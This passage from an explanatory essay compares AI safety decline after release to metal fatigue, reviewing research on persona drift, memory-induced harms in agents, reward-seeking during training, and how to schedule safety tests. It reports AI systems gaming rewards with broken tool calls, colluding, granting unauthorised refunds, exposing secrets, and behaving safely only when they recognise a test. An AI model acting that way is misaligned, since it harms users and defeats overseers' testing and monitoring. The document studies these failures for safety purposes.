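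- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which it removed on 20 April.

These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A wider set of tests later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one score by 3%.

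The first two faults overlapped for less than two weeks, and the third began after Anthropic had fixed both. Someone who had only the complaints might have inferred a steady decline and looked for a single growing fault. Engineers needed a dated record of every change, including those that did not alter the model's weights, to find the real causes.

### When a conversation grows long

A model's behavior can also change over a long conversation, without any update. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

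"Degrade" is misleading here because the model's weights stay fixed during a conversation while the text it processes changes. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suggested that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the instructions at its start.

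OpenAI's own tests later found an updated GPT-5 to be more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. A rate of 95% cannot rise by half, so the later tests must have been harder. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first would leave 40% of responses unsafe and the second 10%.

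### Measuring a shift in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes inside three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, had each model answer questions as its normal helpful self and as 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. Each time, they recorded its activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how close the model is to its normal character.

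Other AI models then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In a separate test, models that were further from their normal character after one message were more likely to give a harmful answer to the next (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52).

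The model was mostly responding to what the user had just written, so its drift did not accumulate as fatigue damage does. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model ended up, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had just moved. If each message added a little damage, the latest message should predict that movement. A conversation can still lead the model steadily away from where it started, because each message depends on the earlier ones, but the build-up is then in the conversation rather than the model.

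The models could also recover. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

The team also tried to hold models in place, a method they call activation capping. If h is the model's activations at one stage of processing and v is the axis, as a direction of length 1, the model's position is p = h·v. Whenever p falls below a chosen floor τ, the method replaces h with

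h + (τ − p)v

which moves the model back to the floor and changes nothing else. On prompts designed to draw a model into a harmful role, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Those prompts had worked 65% to 88% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed.

In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, telling the user "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, the model gave more cautious answers to the same messages. Most of these experiments used simulated users, however, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

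### Tests on newer models

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 models and 57 real working sessions, most of them programming, some with thousands of steps. The researchers copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. Another AI model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched a typical assistant's cautious manner. For 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length.

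The change usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no change after 5 steps, a drop of 0.68 after 25 and a drop of 0.60 after 1,500. Across the 57 sessions, drift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, whereas a fatigue crack grows faster over time.

The drop varies widely among newer models. In tests from September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Its size depends on which AI model does the scoring. Five scorers ranked the models' drift in broadly the same order, but differed on whether Claude Sonnet 5 showed any drop at all.

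These scores measure a model's manner, and naming a favourite programming language does not make a model dangerous. OpenAI's safeguard figures compare models before and after an update, not short conversations with long ones, so they do not show whether the safeguards weaken early or late in a conversation.

Attempts to use the Assistant Axis elsewhere have had mixed results. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the axis after a long session, but the model did not return to its usual way of answering. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, found that retrained versions of the same model had moved along the axis, but that capping did not change the behaviour being tested. The axis may therefore track a shift in character without controlling every behaviour that changes.

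A plain reminder worked better. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange telling Claude Sonnet 5 that it was an AI without preferences, and its average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure raised it to about 2, so part of the benefit came from the interruption itself. The reminder was still working about 100 messages later.

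## AI agents that keep memories or learn from their own work

Many AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, now carry information from one task to the next. Some keep notes and read them later, and developers retrain a few on records of their recent work. Because their past can affect their later behaviour, these agents are a better place than single updates to look for damage that accumulates like fatigue.

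### Storing, retrieving and acting

After a task, an AI agent with memory stores a record, which may be the full exchange, a summary or a rule drawn from the exchange. When a new request arrives, the agent searches for records that are recent or similar in meaning to the request and adds them to the text the model reads. The model then acts on the request and the records together.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the storing step roughly as

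M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is the record of that session, and U is the procedure that combines them into a new memory. A mistake in the old memory can therefore pass into the new one. It can also affect what the agent does during the session, and so what goes into H(t).

Retraining changes the weights, θ, instead:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ηg(t)

Here g(t) is the direction of change that would have raised the model's score on its recent work, and η sets the size of the step. A change to the weights can affect any answer, while a stored note affects only the answers for which the system retrieves it. A person can read a note and delete it, but nobody can tell what a weight change does by looking at the numbers.

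Memory is now a common feature of AI products. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that memory is on by default for Claude users on the Free, Pro and Max plans, but that Claude does not store some information, such as government ID numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that Claude's chat and its Cowork agent now share one memory, which Claude Code does not use. When Anthropic moved users to its current memory system, it let them export their old notes until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT also has long-term memory, even on its free tier.

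Frequent retraining on users' work seems to be rarer. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals, adjusts the weights and can release a new version every five hours. At that pace it would release about 1,750 versions a year, compared with five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. According to a summary of Cursor's account on daily.dev, users kept slightly more of Composer's edits after this training. But the model also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

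### Two severance payments and a third

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how harmless memories can combine. An office assistant handles an email about employee A, who is to receive £15,000 in severance pay, and later one about employee B, who is to receive £25,000. Both emails are authorised, and the assistant stores both.

The memory system then condenses them into one line: "Severance payments of £15K-£25K for European staff." When employee C later asks what severance to expect, the assistant retrieves the line and replies, "You will receive £20,000."

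Nobody had authorised that figure. The summary turned two people's payments into a range for a whole group, and the assistant then promised C the midpoint. The two steps caused harm in combination, as small cracks did when they joined on Aloha Flight 243. Keeping the emails word for word would have avoided this error, but the assistant might then have told C what A and B were getting. If the assistant stores its own reply, the next summary will have three payments to draw on, including the one it made up.

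### Risk that rises as memory grows

To find out whether such errors become more common over time, Al-Tawaha and colleagues simulated a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 routine requests. After every 200 requests, they copied the agent's memory and gave the agent the same 40 test requests, once with the memory and once without. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to something the agent had stored.

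Using the same test requests each time matters because a change in the requests can be mistaken for a change in the agent. In a preliminary trial, the team counted violations as an agent worked through a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The running total rose, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company got into trouble.

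In the controlled test, memory designs that searched widely through old records led to violations on a growing share of the test requests, reaching between 30% and 50%. The rate stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a design that favoured recent exchanges. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the 40 test requests had already caused trouble in a pilot run. A random sample of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

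The checkpoints are close enough together to establish a rise, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues do not claim that it accelerates the way crack growth does. Shuffling the stored requests left most of the rise in place, so the amount in memory mattered more than the order. In metal, the order of loads can matter a great deal, as the Mustang wing tests showed.

The team also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that work on a user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. In each of 20 programming tasks, an earlier note by the agent described a workflow that would expose a password or similar secret. The researchers kept the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of harmless, unrelated history around it. Exposures became more common in all seven combinations of model and agent, with the smallest rise for Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.4, the rate levelled off at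 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw. Four memory sizes and 20 tasks are too few to show whether exposures rose at a constant or changing rate as memory grew.

### Gradual loss in the weights, sudden change in memory

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) distinguish four parts of an agent that can change as it learns: the model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They report safety problems in all four.

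In the memory test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and storing strategies from its attempts. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the workflow test, a program spent 20 rounds improving how another agent wrote code, and that agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and chose one, and it could choose a harmful answer because that answer was more detailed.

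Both comparisons have only a starting value and a final one, so the loss could have been steady or sudden. In the tool test, agents built on eight models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. This is a high failure rate, but it isn't evidence of drift because the test had no starting value.

Two other tests measured safety repeatedly, and the pattern of decline differed. Shao and colleagues checked the safety of two small Qwen models every 10 steps for 200 steps as the models trained themselves on coding problems they had created, and it declined gradually. But a customer-service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for most of its first 60 rounds and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings.

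The researchers tested the service agent every 10 rounds with only 10 queries, so they could not tell exactly when the change happened or detect a smaller one before it. Judging from the logs, a single event still probably caused the change, which makes it more like an overload than fatigue. Giving the agent the same refund in round 5 would help to show whether the earlier memories had made the change more likely.

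Long-running agents can also fail suddenly without any obvious build-up. *Vending-Bench*, a test discussed in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), has agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop of bad decisions in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the model's context window was.

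The gradual decline in safety from self-training may not continue indefinitely. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, followed three small models for 500 steps, using two self-training methods, one of which was also used in Shao's test. The models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps, then levelled off at around 70% to 75%, whereas a fatigue crack speeds up as it grows. Shao's test ended at 200 steps, so it could have captured only the early part of the same curve, although the models differed.

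### Learning the wrong lesson from easy problems

An agent can also pick up a habit from a record of its own successes, with no change to its weights. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) let models solve a maths problem either directly, which deducted 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one.

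A model that can solve an easy problem with or without the tool earns 1.0 point without it and 0.5 with it, so avoiding the tool is sensible. On a hard problem, the tool is worth the points it loses if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers let each model solve up to five easy problems, kept the record in its prompt, and then measured how often it used the tool on hard problems.

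| Easy problems first | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, trained on preferred answers | Qwen3-4B, trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |

Han and colleagues describe a tipping point, with the sharpest fall in tool use between two and three easy problems. Their figures do not support this, because all three Qwen versions had their largest fall earlier. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, tool use dropped by 16 points after the first problem and by about 5 after the last. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell once and then stayed roughly level. Six measurements show the decline slowing but are too few to establish where the Qwen models would have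 settled.

Accuracy on the hard problems also fell, from 59.2% to 45.2% for the version trained with reinforcement learning and from 54.8% to 50.3% for the original Qwen model. The percentages are consistent with a set of 157 problems. On a set that size, chance alone typically moves a score by about 4 points, so the original model's drop may be noise.

In another experiment, eight copies of a model repeatedly chose whether to collude, which was rewarded only if enough of them joined in. Collusion spread over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but early failures discouraged it when the game required six or eight. Feedback from experience can therefore move an agent back towards good behaviour as well as away from it. Three rounds are too few to say much more about how collusion changes over time.

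### Agents that did not drift

In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The researchers gave each agent one goal, such as maximising profit, and used news stories and emails to press it towards a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and compared each run with one without pressure, using 20 random variations.

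Four models given a brief statement of the profit goal drifted by 0.51 to 0.93. Telling them that this was their only goal nearly removed the drift. The drift returned when the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then switch back, and it was greater after longer temporary phases. Even then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong kind of stock in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old holdings.

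When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the phase with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their own past actions, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Thirty measurements are enough to rule out a gradual rise over that period. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A company that upgrades an agent's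 model but keeps its old records could run into the same problem.

Memory can also make agents better. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents worked through a long series of tasks, and those with a memory outperformed those without one by a growing margin over five checkpoints. The scores were running averages, which can hide a decline near the end. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept condensing its memory. The memory helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with none, so a short test could easily show only the improvement.

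Averages can also hide a few bad runs. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, taught agents a trading skill, gave them three unrelated lessons, and then tested the skill again. They tried nine methods of carrying something forward between lessons. With eight of them, agents lost less of the skill than an agent that carried nothing forward. The exception was SkillOpt, whose worst tenth of runs accounted for almost all of its extra loss. For someone running many agents, this resembles scatter in metal parts.

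### Do these experiments measure real drift?

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) let a personal assistant revise its instructions, memory or tools during five tasks and then gave it five safety tests. It searched for revealing versions of these tests, deliberately looking for ones that the unrevised agent would pass. In the tests this search selected, the revised agents failed 316 of 720 and the unrevised agents failed none. Across all 3,435 versions tried, the failure rates were 32% for the revised agents and 24% for the unrevised ones.

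The smaller gap is more informative, though it still comes from tasks the researchers had been adjusting to provoke failures. Only the revised agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unrevised agent failed in 242. Revision therefore seems to have made failures more likely, but many would have happened anyway. The revised agents were also more useful, completing 47% of the selected tasks, compared with 36% before revision.

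In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also refined their scenarios repeatedly. They stored harmless facts about a user, such as a dislike of spending money, and found that these changed the agents' settings for unrelated professional work. Depending on the model, the settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored facts were neutral. This is good evidence that an irrelevant memory can affect a decision, but it does not show how often that happens in ordinary use or whether it happens more as memories accumulate.

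One reasonable objection to the 2025 results is that they come from older models, and the trading test supports this objection. It is less convincing for the memory results, because Das and colleagues used more recent models. Kimi K2.5 failed 61% of the selected tests, Grok 4.3 failed 41% and GPT-5.6 Luna failed 30%. Newer models may well do better, but none of these safety experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

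The trading agents also faced constant pressure to change their goal, and Arike and colleagues accept that a real agent is unlikely to work under such conditions. Al-Tawaha's test is less open to this objection, because its requests were routine and only the memory changed. But the offices were mostly simulated, and the assistant handled thousands of requests without being corrected by a manager.

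An AI agent can seem less safe when it has only become less skilled. For example, an agent that stops using a coding tool gets more sums wrong without becoming more willing to do harm. Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of decline in ten memory systems over 50 sessions, with the model's weights fixed. When GPT-4o-mini kept a running summary, the summary had lost 88% of the facts by the end. Keeping every record avoided such losses, but the agent then gave an outdated answer for 57% of the facts that had changed. Claude Haiku 5.5, managing its own notes, lost no more than 4% on any of the study's four measures. Each system had ten checkpoints, enough to show the overall decline, and the speed and shape of that decline varied with the system's design.

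Forgetting becomes a safety problem when an agent loses a safety instruction. *The Horizon Gap* points out that when a system condenses its records to keep what is useful for the task, nothing makes it keep a rule that has not come up yet. An agent could then pass every test of its work even though it has lost a limit on what it may do.

### Remedies for memory

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to treat its memories. When Shao and colleagues instructed their programming agent to use them as references rather than rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, which recovered little more than a quarter of the loss.

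Limiting what the agent retrieves can work better. The design that favoured recent exchanges kept violations flat in Al-Tawaha's test, but an assistant that seldom retrieves older ones loses much of the benefit of memory. The team also built a monitor that checks retrieved records before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office. Judging by its overall scores, roughly half of its alarms were false, so having a person review every alarm would create a lot of work.

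Das and colleagues monitored the model's written reasoning instead. Their system stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures when the agent had revised its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had revised its tools. A tool can cause harm even when the reasoning looks normal. One agent, for example, had written a tool that left private details visible unless someone asked it to hide them.

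Memories can also become wrong because the world has changed. In *GLOVE* (2026), an agent's success rate in a simulated online shop fell from 85% to zero after the researchers changed the meaning of the information it relied on. Agents that checked their memories against the new environment recovered to around 90%. A fixed expiry date would not have helped much, because the memories were useful until the change.

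Another approach, used in *DoppelVet* (2026), is to compare an agent's proposed new version with the current one before accepting it. Over ten generations without this check, 30.4% of runs became less safe at some point, but only 7.8% were still less safe at the end. Unlike cracked spars, which never recover on their own, about three-quarters of the agents that got worse had recovered by the end, even though the experimenters had disabled monitoring and rollback.

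With the check, only 0.4% of runs became less safe at any point, and the agents could still make about 90% of the safe changes. The method may work less well elsewhere, since its score for telling safe from harmful behaviour was 0.97 on one set of tests but only 0.69 and 0.77 on two others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Comparing each version only with the one before could also miss a gradual decline if each step is too small to detect.

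Deleting a bad memory may not be enough, because the agent may already have used it in summaries and plans. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested this on three families of models. Every deletion method of the kind that current products use left some detectable trace. Going back to a saved state and repeating only the affected steps without the bad record worked as well as resetting the agent completely, and took a fraction of the work. This requires the developer to have saved earlier states and tracked which later notes came from which record.

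## Whether scheduled inspection can work for AI systems that change after release

Comparing each new version of an agent with the one before, as in *DoppelVet*, can miss a decline made up of very small steps. Aircraft engineers have the same difficulty with cracks, so they calculate when a crack will be long enough to find and when it will break the part, and schedule at least two inspections in between.

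That calculation requires a measure of damage, the smallest amount inspectors can reliably find, a law for how fast damage grows, and the amount at which the part fails. Inspection also requires a way to repair the damage. AI developers have reasonable versions of some of these, but they have no growth law, and without one nobody can calculate an inspection interval.

### What a test can measure

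Crack length is a good measure of damage because engineers can use it to calculate a part's remaining strength long before the part breaks. An AI agent's unsafe-action rate, the share of tasks on which it does something unsafe, gives no such warning because it counts only failures that have already happened. It also covers only the failures that testers look for. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, so repeating them every week would not have caught the change in GPT-4o.

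Measurements from inside a model might give earlier warning. One candidate is the model's position on the Assistant Axis, but this predicts harmful answers only moderately well.

The smallest detectable amount is easier to work out. If an agent acts unsafely on a proportion p of tasks, the chance that a test of n tasks includes at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent fails 0.23% of tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If the agent passes all 1,000, the operator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%. Aircraft inspectors are required to find 29 cracks out of 29 for the same reason.

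The formula assumes that the scorer recognises every unsafe action. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on AI monitoring warns that many techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Aircraft engineers learn the limits of an inspection method by trying it on cracks of known size. Developers could train a known fault into a copy of a model and see how often their tests find it. But a planted fault might be easier to find than a natural one, just as Boeing's saw cuts may have been more severe than natural cracks.

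### The search for a growth law

The closest thing to a growth law comes from research on reinforcement learning. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, treats the training pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that.

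Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait that nobody rewarded. They borrow an equation that the biologist George Price developed to describe natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

T is the average level of the trait, and s is the score of a single answer. ω is the factor by which a training update multiplies the probability of that answer. The first term, a covariance, is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in an answer's score, and is zero for a trait like flattery because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

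For example, suppose that 10% of answers flatter the user. Flattering answers score 1 and the rest score 0. An update makes each flattering answer 1.2 times as likely, perhaps because flattering answers are also clearer and clearer answers earn more reward. Flattering answers rise to 12% of the total, and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, which equals the increase.

If each later update favoured flattery by the same relative amount, flattering answers would make up half of all answers after about 11 updates and 90% after about 22. The increase would speed up at first, as crack growth does, and then slow down as the share approached 100%. A trait that never appears in any answer cannot spread this way, because training has no examples of it to reinforce.

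Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt in the main runs included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The model earned a reward only for being correct. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. Over 100 updates, estimates from the equation closely matched the measured changes.

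The equation is less useful for scheduling inspections than the Paris law, which engineers can use to predict a crack's growth from the stress they expect. Soubki and colleagues had to compare the model before and after each update to find ω, so the equation accounts only for a change that has already happened.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post about a simplified mathematical model, comes closer to a forecast. In the model, an AI system can do well either by learning skills specific to each task or by reasoning about the reward. Training reinforces a task-specific skill mostly on one kind of task, but it can reinforce reward-seeking on all of them. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. On logarithmic axes, the boundary where it starts to dominate is close to a straight line, as the Paris law is. This result depends on reward-seeking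 giving an advantage on average and transferring between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small models built for the purpose.

Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking grows during real training. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3, none with safety training, from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it suggests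 that a growth rate measured on one model may not apply to another.

A model's weights can be more predictable than its traits. Yuchen et al., in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied 13 models and 10 training algorithms and found that the main part of the weight change follows a straight line during training. By extrapolating from early versions, they sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This method forecasts reasoning ability within a single training run, not whether the finished model will become less safe in use.

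These results do not yet give a growth law for a released system. The Price equation would still hold, because it applies to any change in how likely each answer is, including one caused by a new memory. But during training the developer knows the reward, which gives some clue about which answers will become more likely. An agent's memory depends on what users ask for and what happens next, which is much harder to put into a formula. The framework might better fit Cursor's frequent retraining on users' work, because that is still reinforcement learning, with data from users.

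### How much drift is too much

A crack can grow to half its critical length, which depends on the stress and the toughness of the metal, without harming anyone. An AI agent has no comparable safe period. With an unsafe-action rate of only 0.1%, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day already acts unsafely about ten times a day.

The operator therefore must set the critical rate by deciding how much harm to accept. A rate that is tolerable for an agent that drafts emails may be far too high for one that makes payments. Giving the email agent access to a bank account lowers its critical rate at once, even though the agent has not changed, much as a higher stress shortens the critical crack length.

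Repair is the easiest of the five for AI, at least when the operator has saved an earlier version. But restoring that version doesn't undo emails the system has already sent or payments it has already made, and may bring back an older fault.

### An agent tested once a month

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and acts unsafely on 0.01% of them at release, and that this rate then doubles every 30 days. The steady doubling is hypothetical, chosen to make scheduled inspection as likely as possible to work. The operator tests the agent on 1,000 new tasks at release and every 30 days afterwards.

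| Day | Unsafe-action rate | Chance that this test finds a failure | Chance that any test so far has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 18% | 26% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 33% | 50% |
| 90 | 0.08% | 55% | 78% |
| 120 | 0.16% | 80% | 96% |
| 150 | 0.32% | 96% | 99.8% |

If the operator sets the critical rate at 1%, the agent reaches it on about day 199. From about day 136, when the rate reaches 0.23%, a single test has at least a 90% chance of finding a failure. That leaves 63 days, and the aircraft rule of inspecting at half that interval gives a test about once a month. The monthly schedule therefore works under these assumptions, although the agent will have acted unsafely about 950 times by day 136.

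With 10,000 tasks in each test, the operator could reliably detect the problem from about day 36, and the interval between tests could be 82 days. Ten times as many tasks therefore allow an interval only about two and a half times as long.

The last column of the table holds only if each test uses new tasks. If the operator reuses the same 1,000 tasks and the agent handles each one much as it did before, the earlier tests add almost nothing. But fixed tasks make scores from different dates comparable, as in Al-Tawaha's test, so an operator could use a mix of new and fixed tasks.

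### When the change is sudden

Now suppose the rate stays at 0.01% until day 91, when an update or a stored memory raises it to 5%. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds changed roughly this way. The test on day 90 gives no warning because the rate has not yet risen. The test on day 120 is almost certain to find the problem, but by then the agent has acted unsafely about 14,500 times.

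Scheduled inspection depends on a period in which the damage is detectable but not yet critical. A sudden change skips that period, so a better growth law would not help. The operator can only shorten the interval between tests. If the change is equally likely on any day, it will go unnoticed for half an interval on average, even with a perfect test.

But an AI test is much easier to divide up than an aircraft inspection, which may require mechanics to open up the structure. The operator could run 33 tasks a day instead of 1,000 a month, for about the same cost. After the jump to 5%, the daily tests would have an 82% chance of finding a failure on the first day and a 97% chance by the second. Pooling a month of daily results would detect slow growth about two weeks later than one large test at the end of the month. That delay is worth accepting because daily testing would find the sudden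 change four weeks sooner.

Monitoring the agent's real work gives a much larger sample. If the agent does 10,000 tasks a day and acts unsafely in 0.01% of them, the original rate, a monitor that recognises only half of unsafe actions would have a 97% chance of catching at least one in the first week. But if the monitor also flags 1% of safe tasks, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, or nearly 200 for every real one. People who check these alarms could easily stop expecting a real one, as Aloha's inspectors may have stopped expecting cracks after checking hundreds of sound rivets.

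### One fault in every copy

Aircraft built to the same drawing crack at different ages, so operators can learn from the first one to crack before the others do. Identical copies of an AI model don't vary in this way, so a test result from one copy applies to all of them under the same conditions. This makes testing more efficient, but it also means that a fault is present in every copy at once.

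A developer can get some of the early warning that an aircraft fleet provides by first releasing a version to a small group of users. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but it judged the trial partly by ratings that the fault raised.

Scatter returns when agents keep their own memories, because copies with identical weights then diverge. Testing a new copy does not show how an agent will behave after reading six months of notes. If one agent in a hundred has stored something that makes it unsafe, the operator must sample about 300 agents to have a 95% chance of including an unsafe one. The operator would also have to test the agents with their memories, which may contain users' private information.

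Even an unchanged agent can become less safe if people use it for different work, and the old tests may miss this because they no longer represent what it does. The US Air Force made the mistake of relying on outdated tests with the T-38 trainer. An AI operator could keep the test up to date by regularly drawing new tasks from recent use, but someone would have to judge which of those tasks the agent handled safely.

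### Models that recognise a test

A crack does not change when an inspector looks at it, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

In a pre-release test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered this in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the rate was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as whether a model resists being shut down. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend. A model may also consider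 whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

Reading a model's reasoning is not a complete check. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released between those two models, had significant rates of evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. It also examined how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. These can differ, since a model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to tell.

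Suppose the hypothetical agent recognises nine test tasks in ten and always behaves safely in those. Only 100 of the tasks in a 1,000-task test can then reveal a failure. The chance of finding one on day 150 falls from 96% to 27%, and the test doesn't become reliable until about day 235, more than a month after the agent has passed the critical failure rate of 1%. The operator could compensate by using 10,000 tasks, but if the agent recognised every task, no number would be enough. Repeating the same kind of test would also add little, because the agent would recognise it again.

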